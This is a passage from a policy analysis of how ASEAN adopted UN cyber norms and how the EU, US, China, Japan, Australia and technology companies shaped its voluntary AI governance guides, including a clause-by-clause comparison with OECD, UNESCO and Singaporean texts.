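Public attribution means saying openly who was behind an attack. ASEAN's checklist suggests that each government write a framework for deciding when to do this, including questions such as whether it is in the state's interest. ASEAN has no shared process for deciding whether someone has broken a norm. In *After the Checklist*, a commentary for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, Priyandita (2026) argues that norms mean little without a prospect of accountability. He proposes that willing members pool their forensic skills and start by naming criminals, because members' relations with the state most often implicated in attacks on the region differ too much for them to accuse it jointly.

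In July 2025 Singapore's government announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Private researchers had linked the group to China, but the government did not name any country. ASEAN as a whole is even more cautious. It holds regular cyber policy talks with the United States, China, Russia, India and Australia, under terms that let participants exchange views but not advocate particular positions.

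Restraint is harder to assess, since governments rarely admit to hacking. Security companies have long linked a spying group called OceanLotus to Vietnam, which denies any involvement. In 2017 one of them, Volexity, reported that the group had compromised ASEAN's website and government sites in Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. This happened before ASEAN subscribed to the norms, and spying may not violate them anyway. But it gives reason to ask about members' own cyber operations, which ASEAN's new strategy does not cover.

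The checklist also recommends, under norm (f), that governments explain how they think international law applies to their operations. RSIS found that by November 2025 only two of ASEAN's eleven members, Singapore and Thailand, had published such a position.

### Laws, disclosure and scam centres

Most members have passed laws that fit norm (g). The 2026 strategy lists measures to protect critical information infrastructure in Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, and drafts or pending bills in Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. It lists nothing for Myanmar or Timor-Leste. Singapore and Vietnam passed their main cybersecurity laws in 2018, some months before the ministers subscribed to the norms, so the subscription cannot have caused those laws. The others came later, but ransomware may have prompted them more than the norms did. Indonesia, for instance, lost access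 to a national data centre in a 2024 attack.

A law can also serve one norm at the expense of another. Vietnam's 2018 law protected important systems but required online platforms to remove content within a day if the authorities objected to it, which is hard to reconcile with norm (e).

Some governments have become more open about cyber incidents. In March 2025 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, disclosed that hackers had demanded US$10 million from the national airport operator. In November 2026 Singapore announced that the monthly average of reported incidents since September was triple that of January to August (Xinhua's *Singapore sees reported cyber incidents triple since September* (2026)). It described the incidents as opportunistic and not part of a coordinated campaign against the country. This openness is useful, but it comes from individual governments, and neither announcement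 accused another state.

Scam centres are the most visible failure. Criminal groups in several Southeast Asian countries run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people online. Thais lost 79.5 billion baht to online fraud between 2022 and 2024, according to the 2026 strategy. RSIS treats the compounds as a violation of norm (c) and notes allegations that local officials took bribes to ignore them. An "internationally wrongful act" is one for which a state is responsible, so a private fraud ring may fall outside norm (c), but norm (d), on cooperation against crime, clearly applies.

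Cooperation has increased. ASEAN has a working group on online scams, and its digital ministers endorsed guidance on anti-scam policy in January 2026. Thailand took a much stronger step in February 2025, when it cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to several towns in Myanmar that housed scam centres. It acted after strong pressure from China, whose citizens were among the victims, and a UN norm probably had little to do with the decision.

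### Why cyber norms went further than human rights

On the five questions for a borrowed norm, the two cases differ most in the pruning, the institutions and the conduct:

| | Human rights | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign wording | Edited in the 2012 declaration | All eleven norms accepted unchanged |
| Main pruning | Neighbours' and regional bodies' means of acting on abuses | Little in the text; restraint and human rights in practice |
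| Local norm that helped | Non-interference, used to limit the import | Sovereignty, which the UN experts had also endorsed |
| New institution | A commission that cannot rule on complaints | A response team that cannot investigate members |
| Conduct | Little change in how governments treat critics | More training, sharing and protective law; little visible restraint |

ASEAN has therefore localized the cooperative part of the cyber norms and, as far as outsiders can tell, decoupled from the rest.

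Uptake of the cyber norms "went further" partly because they required less. The two new institutions are more alike than the difference in uptake suggests, since neither can hold a government responsible for anything. ASEAN had to prune that power from the human rights norm, but the UN experts had never put it into the cyber norms, so ASEAN could accept them whole.

The cyber norms also offered governments more, because most of the norms help a state protect itself. Even governments that jail their critics want to keep their power stations running.

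### Which explanation fits best?

The best explanation of which parts members took up is that they preferred those that limited their sovereignty least. Money and effort were probably not the main obstacle, because members set up an office costing US$10.1 million, while a statement that nobody should attack response teams, which would cost almost nothing, was still only a suggestion in 2026. Such a statement would limit members' own operations and might look like criticism of a powerful partner. The small number of published legal positions also fits this explanation, although this evidence is weaker because some members have few lawyers who could write one.

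Singapore's role explains the timing better than the content. ASEAN subscribed to the norms in the year Singapore chaired it, and the regional response team went from an unfunded plan to a working office within fourteen months of Singapore's offer to pay. But Singapore has also published a legal position and become more willing to talk about who attacks it, and most of its neighbours have not followed. Singapore could speed up what they were prepared to accept. Malaysia was also an insider proponent, and led or shared much of the work. Human rights had insider proponents too, but they achieved much less.

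Outside funding does not explain very well why ASEAN subscribed to the norms. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, with the British and Australian foreign ministries, ran a programme to help ASEAN implement them, but Cybil Portal's *Supporting the Implementation of the UN Norms of Responsible State Behaviour* dates its start to January 2019, after the ministers had agreed. Earlier foreign projects may have made agreement easier. Nor does funding explain why ASEAN treated cyber norms differently from human rights, because foreign donors could pay for human rights training too. It does help explain how much training took place. ASEAN acknowledges in its strategy that it "leans on the international community" for training, and some of the programmes might not survive without Japan or other donors.

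The fourth explanation is that officials could break the cyber norms into technical tasks. This surely helped poorer members, who could send staff to a course or name a contact before they had a cyber policy. But this explanation is not enough by itself, because the checklist also breaks norm (f) into tasks, such as agreeing limits with the military or letting a parliamentary committee oversee cyber operations. The 2026 strategy records no member doing either. Members carried out technical tasks when these left them free to act as before, so this explanation depends largely on the one about sovereignty.

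Singapore both promoted and funded the response team, so the effect of its advocacy cannot be separated from the effect of its money. A better test would be a cyber project that a respected but poor member promoted without a donor, but ASEAN has not yet had such a project.

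## Who is promoting AI rules in Southeast Asia?

AI rules have come to Southeast Asia from several governments, a UN agency and the companies that sell the technology, whereas ASEAN received the UN's cyber norms as one finished text. In October 2024, for example, ASEAN's leaders adopted a digital statement with China one day and an AI statement with the United States the next.

### The European Union

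In 2023, while it was still negotiating its AI Act, the European Union (EU) sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines. It wanted their governments to adopt similar rules, such as a requirement that companies disclose AI-generated content. Many countries had already modelled their privacy laws on the EU's. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted the AI rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" in the same way, according to BusinessWorld's *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*.

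Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed before adapting its rules, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would stifle innovation. By October 2023 ASEAN was circulating a draft of a voluntary guide. Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported that ASEAN set no category of unacceptable risk, unlike the EU, which planned to ban some uses of AI. Officials in three ASEAN member states thought the EU was regulating before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits.

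The European Commission then told Reuters that it was "not seeking full harmonisation" and cared more about similar principles. Zimmermann saw donors in Guatemala retreat in much the same way.

The EU also had little to offer in return. It could make Eastern European countries adopt its rules as a condition of membership, but no Southeast Asian country can join. A Thai company that sells AI in Europe has to follow the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU some influence over exporters but not much over ASEAN. Individual governments could still borrow from the Act, as Vietnam later did for its own AI law.

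Inside the region, the Philippines seemed the most likely promoter of binding rules. In January 2024 Martin Romualdez, then speaker of its House of Representatives, said the country would propose a legal framework for AI when it chaired ASEAN in 2026. *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance* (Wang) links the plan to fears for the country's call centres and other outsourcing businesses, where generative AI threatened an estimated 1.6 million jobs. But in July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao, announced a milder text for that November's summit, a declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI (*Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026).

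### The United States

On 11 October 2024, in Vientiane, Laos, ASEAN and the United States adopted a leaders' statement with twenty commitments on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI (ASEAN, 2024). The United States offered training, help with national AI strategies and "voluntary transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", which does not oblige American companies to transfer anything. ASEAN's leaders agreed to strengthen the safety of AI systems in line with their own Guide, a UN resolution and a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7, a group of rich democracies. They also endorsed President Biden's executive order on AI as a complementary effort.

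Donald Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. Later that year, his administration closed USAID, which had helped with ASEAN's early work on generative AI. The two sides "recalled" the AI statement at their October 2025 summit, according to the chairman's statement (ASEAN, 2025).

By then, American policy was turning towards supply chains. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an alliance meant to reduce China's dominance in semiconductors and rare earths. Only two of its 24 members in July 2026, the Philippines and Singapore, were in ASEAN, according to *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026). The alliance's main Philippine project is an AI manufacturing hub on 1,620 hectares north of Manila. The hub has caused an uproar because it threatens to displace Indigenous families, according to *Global powers converge on Manila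 as ASEAN summit kicks off* (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

Trump's summit with ASEAN's leaders in Manila in November 2026 produced ten principles on online scams but no agreement on AI, according to See (2026), in *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN*. At a separate meeting of the Quad (the US, Australia, India and Japan), he announced that the group would spend more than US$85 million to expand access to "trusted AI ecosystems" across the Indo-Pacific. On the eve of his arrival, the US government issued a rule to curb remote Chinese access to AI servers in five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, including Singapore. ASEAN's members cannot veto that rule, and it may affect the region's data centres more than all twenty commitments from 2024.

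### China

In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI and described the technology as a global public good. Respect for sovereignty fits ASEAN's strongest norm. In Shanghai in July 2026, Kao described the initiative as "sovereignty-focused" and offered China closer coordination on several subjects, including "safety norms". But he also spoke favourably of the American AI Action Plan and the EU's AI Act, so he was hardly choosing China's model over the others.

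China also offers practical help. In early 2026 more than a hundred officials, academics and others from China and ASEAN countries attended an AI training programme and seminar in Kuala Lumpur, according to Cheng (2026). Ma (2026) reported that at the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi that January, the two sides planned to open a digital academy and an AI industry centre within the year. The centre opened in Beijing on 24 May.

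In *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*, Kao (2026) said that ASEAN and China "must move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on deployment. He said the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) could cooperate with China on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. He hoped this would support a governance framework based on "shared consensus between ASEAN and China".

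China's largest step was to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO's priorities are training, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work. China has promised 5,000 training places over five years.

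SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, notes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities. It leaves open whether they will have a real say or adopt Chinese-led standards. WAICO had not settled its leadership by August, so there is little to judge yet.

On 16 November, China and ASEAN named 2027 their Year of AI cooperation. The documents they released that day dealt with their general partnership, energy and forestry, according to *China-ASEAN Summit yields progress on FTA, AI co-op* (2026) in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. The article also describes working projects, including a bilingual AI system that a Chinese border city and neighbouring Vietnamese provinces use to detect disease early, and a crop-monitoring platform that a company from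 southern China helped build for Laos and Cambodia. Officials who already run Chinese systems may later find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt, though the projects themselves do not set rules.

### Japan

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, when the group began the Hiroshima Process on AI. The main product of that process is the code of conduct that ASEAN and the United States cited in 2024. Under the code, organisations that build advanced AI should identify and reduce serious risks before and after release. The code is the closest thing to a frontier safety norm that foreign governments have brought to ASEAN.

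In Hanoi on 15 January 2026, the digital ministers of ASEAN and Japan agreed to map the code to the Expanded Guide, ASEAN's supplement on generative AI. They also agreed to work on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN testing programme. In the same statement (ASEAN, 2026), they promised only to "explore" links between ASEAN members and the Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima Process.

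Mapping the G7 code onto the Expanded Guide is a form of grafting, in which a foreign promoter helps connect a new norm to an existing local one. If officials can show that a clause in the code matches one in the Guide, ASEAN governments need not feel that they are accepting a G7 rule. But a table of matching clauses would not require the foreign companies that build frontier models to do anything. The agreed work on testing methods could matter more, because local officials could use the methods on models that foreign companies already sell in the region.

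### UNESCO and Australia

UNESCO works with one government at a time, so it doesn't need ASEAN's consensus. Most governments in the region have taken up its readiness questionnaire, which covers a country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, and gives officials a basis for recommendations.

The questionnaire is popular partly because it commits governments to little. UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics opposes the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, in which authorities rate citizens by their behaviour. A government can complete the questionnaire without giving up either practice. Still, completing it requires a ministry to find out which laws and skills it lacks, perhaps for the first time.

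Australia is a newer promoter. On 16 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a digital cooperation package for ASEAN to lower regulatory and technical barriers, develop AI safety standards and train workers. He gave few details about funding or implementation, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Announces ASEAN Digital, Energy Packages at Manila Summit* (2026) lists trade, clean energy and maritime security among the subjects in the accompanying leaders' statement, but does not list AI.

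Albanese called Australia's standards "world-leading". They are not yet law, but his government plans to introduce them in parliament in early 2027. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. These requirements are fairly demanding, and if Australia enacts them, ASEAN governments will have a nearby example to study.

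Singapore is the Southeast Asian country most likely to help promote AI rules in the region. On 24 November it signed a joint statement on AI with Australia. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the statement commits both countries to "help shape regional and global approaches to AI" and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026).

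### Technology companies

ASEAN sent technology companies a draft of its Guide for comment months before publishing it. Reuters named Meta, IBM and Google among the recipients. An IBM vice president welcomed the draft's similarity to a voluntary American framework for managing AI risks, and technology executives said ASEAN's approach would limit compliance costs. Wang found no public sign that any Chinese company had received the draft, although China is ASEAN's largest trading partner.

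American companies therefore had a chance to influence the text, while the EU's diplomats had no such chance or at least did not use it. That doesn't prove the companies changed anything. Several governments already preferred voluntary rules, and IBM may have liked the text without having influenced it.

Companies are also partners in ASEAN's programmes. Google's charitable arm has funded AI Ready ASEAN, a training programme of the ASEAN Foundation. In the 2024 statement with the United States, the leaders praised companies for training workers and encouraged them to extend this training to all Southeast Asian countries. The poorest members have good reason to want this help, but accepting it could make officials more reluctant to ask the same companies difficult questions about their models.

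### How the wording changes with the partner

ASEAN's joint texts with China, the United States and Japan differ noticeably on human rights:

| | With China, 10 October 2024 | With the United States, 11 October 2024 | With Japan, 15 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The digital economy, with one clause on AI | AI | AI |
| Adopted by | Leaders | Leaders | Digital ministers |
| What the use of AI should respect | Nothing specified | "human rights, privacy and personal data protection" | "human-centred values, privacy and data governance" |
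| Duty throughout an AI system's life cycle | None | To respect, protect and promote human rights | To respect "human-centricity" |
| Sovereignty | Not mentioned, but cooperation rests on "mutual respect" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but Japan respects ASEAN's "initiative and independence" |

The same ASEAN leaders adopted the Chinese and American texts a day apart in the same city. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese text (ASEAN, 2024) covers subjects such as 5G and digital trade and deals with AI only briefly. But in the American text the leaders also promised a "rights-respecting vision for cyberspace and digital technologies", which would have suited a general digital statement like the Chinese one just as well.

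The Japan-ASEAN text is a better match for the US-ASEAN one, with almost the same title and several clauses that closely follow the American wording. Where the US-ASEAN text has "human rights", the Japan-ASEAN text has language close to that of ASEAN's own Guide, whose principles include human-centricity and privacy and data governance. Japan had no obvious reason to object to "human rights", so either ASEAN asked for the change or Japanese officials guessed what ASEAN would prefer. The date may also matter, since by 2026 the United States was putting less pressure on other governments to use human rights language.

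ASEAN seems to adjust its language to its partner. Its text with the United States refers to the US president's executive order, and its text with Japan includes "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese proposal for letting data cross borders. ASEAN and Japan qualified that phrase by requiring data flows to comply with national laws. ASEAN's statement with China does not include the word "sovereignty", though China may not have asked for it.

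ASEAN gives up little by making these adjustments, because nobody can use the American text to bring a complaint against a member that uses AI to track its critics. ASEAN's members accepted human rights language on similar terms in their 2012 declaration.

### Does competition give ASEAN a choice?

Many diplomats and scholars believe that rivalry among outside powers gives ASEAN room to choose. The membership lists partly support this view. By August 2026, seven ASEAN members had joined WAICO and two had joined Pax Silica, the American alliance, while Thailand and Timor-Leste belonged to neither. No ASEAN member was in both, but Kazakhstan was, so joining one does not rule out the other. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, said that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

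Competition among promoters may also have led them to ask for less. ASEAN could turn down the EU's approach in 2023 without losing access to American or Chinese technology. A promoter that demands strict rules now has to compete with others that offer training and ask for very little. This protects the autonomy of Southeast Asian governments, but it makes it harder to persuade them to adopt strict safety rules.

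Governments have much less freedom to choose when it comes to hardware. Joanne Lin of ISEAS told See that she did not expect ASEAN countries to face an outright choice between the two powers, but she thought the space for technological neutrality was becoming "increasingly constrained" because chips, cloud services and applications depend on one another. A ministry can take both ethics training from China and testing advice from Japan, but a data centre that runs on American chips has to follow American rules about who may use them.

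Individual governments also make most of these choices, and ASEAN has not joined WAICO or Pax Silica as a bloc. If the two organisations' members begin to follow different technical standards, ASEAN will find it harder to agree on a common safety rule. So far the split has not stopped these countries from cooperating, and all of them could still sign the region's digital economy agreement in November 2026.

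### Many promises, uneven delivery

Critics say this diplomacy leaves the region with overlapping promises and little implementation. China, Japan, Australia and the United States, for example, have all offered training. Japan also wants to work with ASEAN on safety testing, China may cooperate on sandboxes, and Australia has promised to help with safety standards. None of the three joint texts contains a budget, a deadline or a way to check compliance.

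The critics are only partly right about implementation. China and ASEAN opened their AI centre four months after announcing the plan in Hanoi. ASEAN credited the United States with fully implementing a joint digital work plan for 2023–2025, though such praise in a diplomatic statement is likely to be generous. The digital economy agreement is legally binding. But these achievements concern trade, skills and the use of AI, and the promises about safe and responsible AI have produced much less.

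Overlapping support can also keep a project going when one partner loses interest. In 2024 the United States promised to cooperate on a Responsible AI Roadmap, ASEAN's working group on AI, discussions about generative AI, and the digital economy agreement. In January 2026 Japan's minister promised to cooperate on the same four things, in the same order. ASEAN had not endorsed the roadmap by mid-2025, but Kao later said that ASEAN approved it that year.

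The newer safety promises depend heavily on ASEAN AI SAFE. Japan has agreed to cooperate on the network's training programme, and Kao has suggested using the network for sandboxes with China. In July 2026, nine months after the leaders agreed to create it, Kao was still promising that ASEAN would formally establish it by the end of the year.

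## What did ASEAN's AI guides keep, drop and add?

The ASEAN Guide of February 2024 was the region's first common text on AI. Its drafters consulted the OECD's principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, but took the structure and many sentences from guidance Singapore had written for companies. The Guide kept most of the technical advice and dropped much of what a person harmed by AI could ask for. The 2025 supplement described frontier risks but left them "for Future Consideration".

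### How much comes from Singapore

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), first published a framework for companies in 2019. The revised edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), has four parts: a company's internal governance, the level of human involvement in AI decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. ASEAN uses the same four parts in the same order and describes each one with the same sentence as PDPC, apart from punctuation. Both texts even contain the same grammatical error, in the phrase "aid organisations in setting its risk appetite".

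The Guide also copies material under the headings. Both texts tell companies to plot the severity of a possible harm against its probability. Both illustrate human control with a doctor who uses AI to help diagnose a patient, and both warn that a person cannot approve every step in high-speed financial trading. ASEAN adapted its risk assessment template from a companion guide that PDPC produced with the World Economic Forum. The Guide also recommends Singapore's advice on redesigning jobs, its AI testing software and a certificate course run by the Singapore Computer Society. Three of the Guide's six case studies come from Singaporean organisations.

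The Guide took less from its other sources. One of its footnotes defines "AI actors" in almost the same words as UNESCO's Recommendation. Its principle of "Privacy and Data Governance" has the same name as one of the seven requirements in the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, which the drafters also consulted. A voluntary European text therefore had some influence on ASEAN, although European diplomats later failed to persuade ASEAN to follow the EU's AI Act.

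Borrowing from Singapore made sense because companies in the region had already tried its framework, and a small ministry in Laos or Cambodia could not easily have written 80 pages of its own. But anything Singapore had left out would stay out unless another government asked for it.

### The seven principles

This section compares the ASEAN Guide with the 2019 version of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, because the OECD's main revision came three months after the Guide. The table sets each ASEAN principle beside the closest wording in its sources.

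| ASEAN principle | Source wording | ASEAN wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | OECD: information should "enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its outcome" | Users should know when a company uses AI and how the system reaches decisions | Kept disclosure and plain explanations; pruned the purpose of challenging an outcome; added protection for trade secrets |
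| Fairness and equity | PDPC: decisions should not "create discriminatory or unjust impacts" | Decisions should not "further exacerbate or amplify" such impacts, and AI should not cause unfair discrimination | Kept the rule against discrimination; pruned the OECD's "social justice"; added regular tests for bias |
| Security and safety | OECD: systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle" | Systems should be "safe and sufficiently secure against malicious attacks" | Kept the aim; added human takeover or safe shutdown, from Singapore |
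| Human-centricity | OECD: AI actors should "respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | Systems should "respect human-centred values and pursue benefits for human society" | Kept "human-centred values", from the OECD's heading; pruned the rule of law, human rights, democracy and labour rights; added advice against manipulative design |
| Privacy and data governance | OECD: "privacy and data protection", in a list of values | Companies must follow data protection laws and ethical principles | Kept; grafted onto the privacy laws of six member states |
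| Accountability and integrity | OECD: AI actors answer for their systems and for respecting the principles | Deployers answer for AI decisions and for obeying laws and ethical principles | Kept; added clear lines of reporting inside the company |
| Robustness and reliability | OECD: systems should "function appropriately", even in "adverse conditions" | Systems should cope with errors and give consistent results | Kept; separated from safety; added rigorous testing before deployment |

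On technical safety, ASEAN added more than it removed. It advises that people should be able to take over from a system that makes unsafe decisions, or that the system should shut itself down safely. This advice goes back to Singapore's 2020 text. The OECD added a similar provision to its principles only in May 2024.

Human rights content was cut the most, in two steps. PDPC built its framework on two principles, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair and that AI should be human-centric. It moved "human rights alignment" to an annex of twelve principles that companies could choose to consult. ASEAN then left out the annex. Human rights do not appear in the Guide's principles, company framework or recommendations to governments. The word "rights" does appear there, but mostly in connection with copyright and personal data.

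ASEAN's governments have signed texts that contain the phrase "human rights", including their own declaration in 2012 and the AI statement with the United States, eight months after the Guide came out. Their human rights record therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why the Guide omits the phrase. The Guide's business audience doesn't explain the omission either, since the OECD asks companies as well as governments to respect human rights.

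The Guide also has no principle of inclusive growth. The OECD's first principle is "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", which includes reducing inequality and protecting the environment. The Guide treats the environment mainly as a matter of measuring and reducing the energy an AI system uses. A theory based on ASEAN's cognitive prior would have predicted that the Guide would keep inclusive growth, because ASEAN's members care a great deal about development and declared it an inalienable right in 2012. Singapore's framework, a template for companies, had no such principle among its two. The drafters probably lost both inclusive growth and human rights for the simpler reason that they started from that template. The cognitive prior may still explain why no government insisted on putting human rights back.

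### How a company rates its risks

ASEAN asks a company first to decide what it wants from an AI system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and then to weigh this against the harm the system could do. The company considers how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect. The answers determine how closely a person should supervise the system:

- With a human in the loop, the AI recommends and a person decides. A doctor might read the AI's suggested diagnosis before making her own.
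- With a human over the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can take over, as a driver does in a partly self-driving car.
- With the human out of the loop, the AI acts alone. An online shop can let software recommend products without anyone approving each one.

These roles come from Singapore. ASEAN added three tiers of risk (minimal, medium and high), which don't fit the method very well. A system poses minimal risk if both the severity and the probability of harm are low, and high risk if the severity "and/or" the probability is high. These definitions fill all four boxes of a grid of severity and probability, leaving none for medium risk. Taken literally, they would make a shop's recommendation system high-risk if it were often slightly wrong, but ASEAN gives shop recommendations as its example of AI that can run by itself, so a company could defend either a high rating or a lower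 one.

The company records its reasoning in a template of 39 questions, such as whether it has tested the system on different demographic groups. The template has no pass mark, and no answer rules a system out. The company also decides which questions are relevant to its business. The template is still useful to a firm that has never thought about these matters. For example, a lender that has to write down where its training data came from may notice that hardly any of it describes farmers.

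### Advice to governments, and what the Guide leaves out

ASEAN recommends that national governments train workers, support AI start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help companies apply the Guide, and teach the public about AI. Most of this corresponds to the second half of the OECD text, which is also addressed to governments. But the OECD also asks governments to review their regulatory frameworks and to use "social dialogue", meaning talks with employers and unions, to make the transition fair for workers. ASEAN proposes retraining for people whose jobs disappear, but it does not suggest that governments look for gaps in their laws or put a regulator in charge of AI. Its recommendations include having companies help write university curricula and having professors spend time working at AI firms.

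At the regional level, ASEAN recommended a working group on AI governance, a version of the Guide covering generative AI, and a collection of examples of organisations applying the Guide. It carried out the first two within a year, which is quick for ASEAN.

The Guide is voluntary and changes nobody's legal rights or duties. It covers "traditional" AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". This wording excludes purely military systems, but it is unclear whether it also excludes dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The difference matters for a company that sells the same drone software to farmers and to an army.

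The Guide also barely covers how states use AI against their own people. It treats facial recognition as an accuracy problem, because some systems have failed to recognise dark-skinned women. UNESCO's Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance, however accurate the system is. A government could argue that its surveillance system complied with the ASEAN Guide as long as the cameras recognised every ethnic group equally well.

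### What a refused borrower can ask for

Suppose a woman in Surabaya applies for a loan through a phone app, and an AI system rejects her because it has confused her with someone who didn't repay a debt.

Under the OECD principles, a lender that uses AI to refuse a woman a loan should give her plain information about the factors and logic behind the refusal so that she can challenge it. UNESCO's Recommendation adds that her government should make sure harm caused by AI is investigated and put right, with strong means of enforcement.

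PDPC turned these duties into suggestions for the lender. The lender could give her an explanation and, for some kinds of decision, a way to contest the result. If customers cannot opt out of the AI system, PDPC considers it "prudent" to consider offering them recourse, such as a review. The annex that ASEAN left out also contains a principle of "externally visible and impartial avenues of redress".

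ASEAN gives the borrower some help. It encourages the lender to tell her that it uses AI, and gives a good example of a useful explanation, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". That might be enough for her to spot the mistake. The lender should also give her a way to correct her personal data, and if a fully automated decision affects her significantly, ASEAN considers it "reasonable" to have a person review it.

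The duties changed as follows:

| Duty in the source | Business practice in the ASEAN Guide |
|---|---|
| Give people what they need to challenge an outcome (OECD) | Offer a review of the decision, as one example of a feedback mechanism |
| Consider recourse for customers who cannot opt out (PDPC) | Collect feedback from them |
| Provide impartial redress (PDPC's annex) | Let the company's own data protection or quality manager run the feedback channel |
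| Investigate and remedy harm (UNESCO, for governments) | None |

The change from recourse to feedback is the most telling because the two texts otherwise match closely. Recourse benefits the customer, while feedback mainly helps the company improve its product. ASEAN weakened the duty even though it strengthened the verb, saying that the company "should" collect feedback where Singapore only thought it prudent to consider recourse.

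ASEAN keeps the word "recourse" in one place, where it says that a company rating a possible harm may consider whether the people affected could obtain recourse. It also mentions challenges, but from the company's side. It advises companies to document their risk assessments partly because the records will be useful "when faced with challenges by individuals".

In one of the Guide's case studies, Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, interprets communication with stakeholders broadly. Gojek uses AI to decide which customers receive discount coupons. It then measures how they respond and gives this "implicit feedback" as its example of communication, though the customers may not know they are communicating with anyone.

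The Guide leaves existing law in place, so the borrower may still have rights under Indonesia's data protection law, which lets people object to some fully automated decisions. A regional guide could hardly create a court for her, but it could have recommended that every government give people like her somewhere to complain outside the company. UNESCO had already recommended this in a text that was no more binding than the Guide.

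### Companies and culture in the drafting

The Guide began with ASEAN's Digital Masterplan 2025, which called for regional advice on AI governance and ethics. The region's technology ministers agreed in February 2023 to write it, and companies had received a draft for comment by October.

The final text suits technology companies quite well. For instance, it tells them to balance transparency against protecting their intellectual property. Their comments in 2023 may not be the reason, because large companies had already had a chance to influence the template. In the template's 2020 edition, PDPC thanks Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce, among others, for their feedback. ASEAN would have inherited any changes they obtained then, even if it had ignored every comment it received in 2023.

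The Guide's references to culture also expand on earlier advice from PDPC, which had told companies to think about differences between societies and gave advertisements for gaming as an example. ASEAN made the point more general and more emphatic. It asks companies to consider "unique local norms and values" when they assess risks, because a product or topic may be acceptable in one country and offensive in another. Given the PDPC precedent, this is not a return of the Asian values debate, though it could be mistaken for one.

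The Guide's clause adds to what companies should consider, whereas the clause on "regional and national context" in the ASEAN Human Rights Declaration lets governments qualify what they owe to individuals. The Guide's clause could do harm if a government used it to press a chatbot company to avoid criticism of the king or the ruling party, but the Guide does not recommend this.

The drafters tied the Guide most clearly to two older local foundations, data protection law and ASEAN's founding declaration of 1967. The Guide names data protection statutes in Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam, and its conclusion repeats the declaration's promise of "active collaboration and mutual assistance". Neither foundation conflicts with the imported principles, so they changed the content little and mainly made it look like ordinary ASEAN business.

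### The Expanded Guide of 2025

ASEAN published the supplement on generative AI on 17 January 2025, at the digital ministers' meeting in Bangkok. Its recommendations are voluntary for member states, according to *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (Juwita, 2025).

The 2024 guide is mostly for companies, but the Expanded Guide is for regional policymakers and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments (ASEAN, 2025). Its advice is therefore for ASEAN itself, which cannot regulate companies.

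Singapore was again the model. The recommendations come under the same nine headings, in the same order, as Singapore's framework for generative AI, published in May 2024. The headings range from accountability and data to safety research and AI for the public good. ASEAN turned these headings into regional projects, which it calls "areas for ASEAN to explore".

ASEAN could, for example, help organisations agree on what counts as an AI incident and how to record one, using terms from cybersecurity and the OECD's work. Reporting might depend on how serious an incident is. ASEAN could also bring developers, cloud companies, regulators and civil society together to write voluntary principles on who is responsible for what, in line with the G7's code of conduct where useful. It could agree on a list of preferred testing tools and develop benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for the region.

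The benchmarks are ASEAN's most distinctive addition. ASEAN points out that leading Western models perform poorly in some of the region's languages and may lack cultural understanding. It describes local alternatives such as PhoGPT, a Vietnamese model trained on more than 102 billion words, and SEA-LION, a family of models from Singapore that covers languages including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. ASEAN was thinking more about performance, fairness and cultural fit, but benchmarks in these languages could also show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English refuses it in Khmer.

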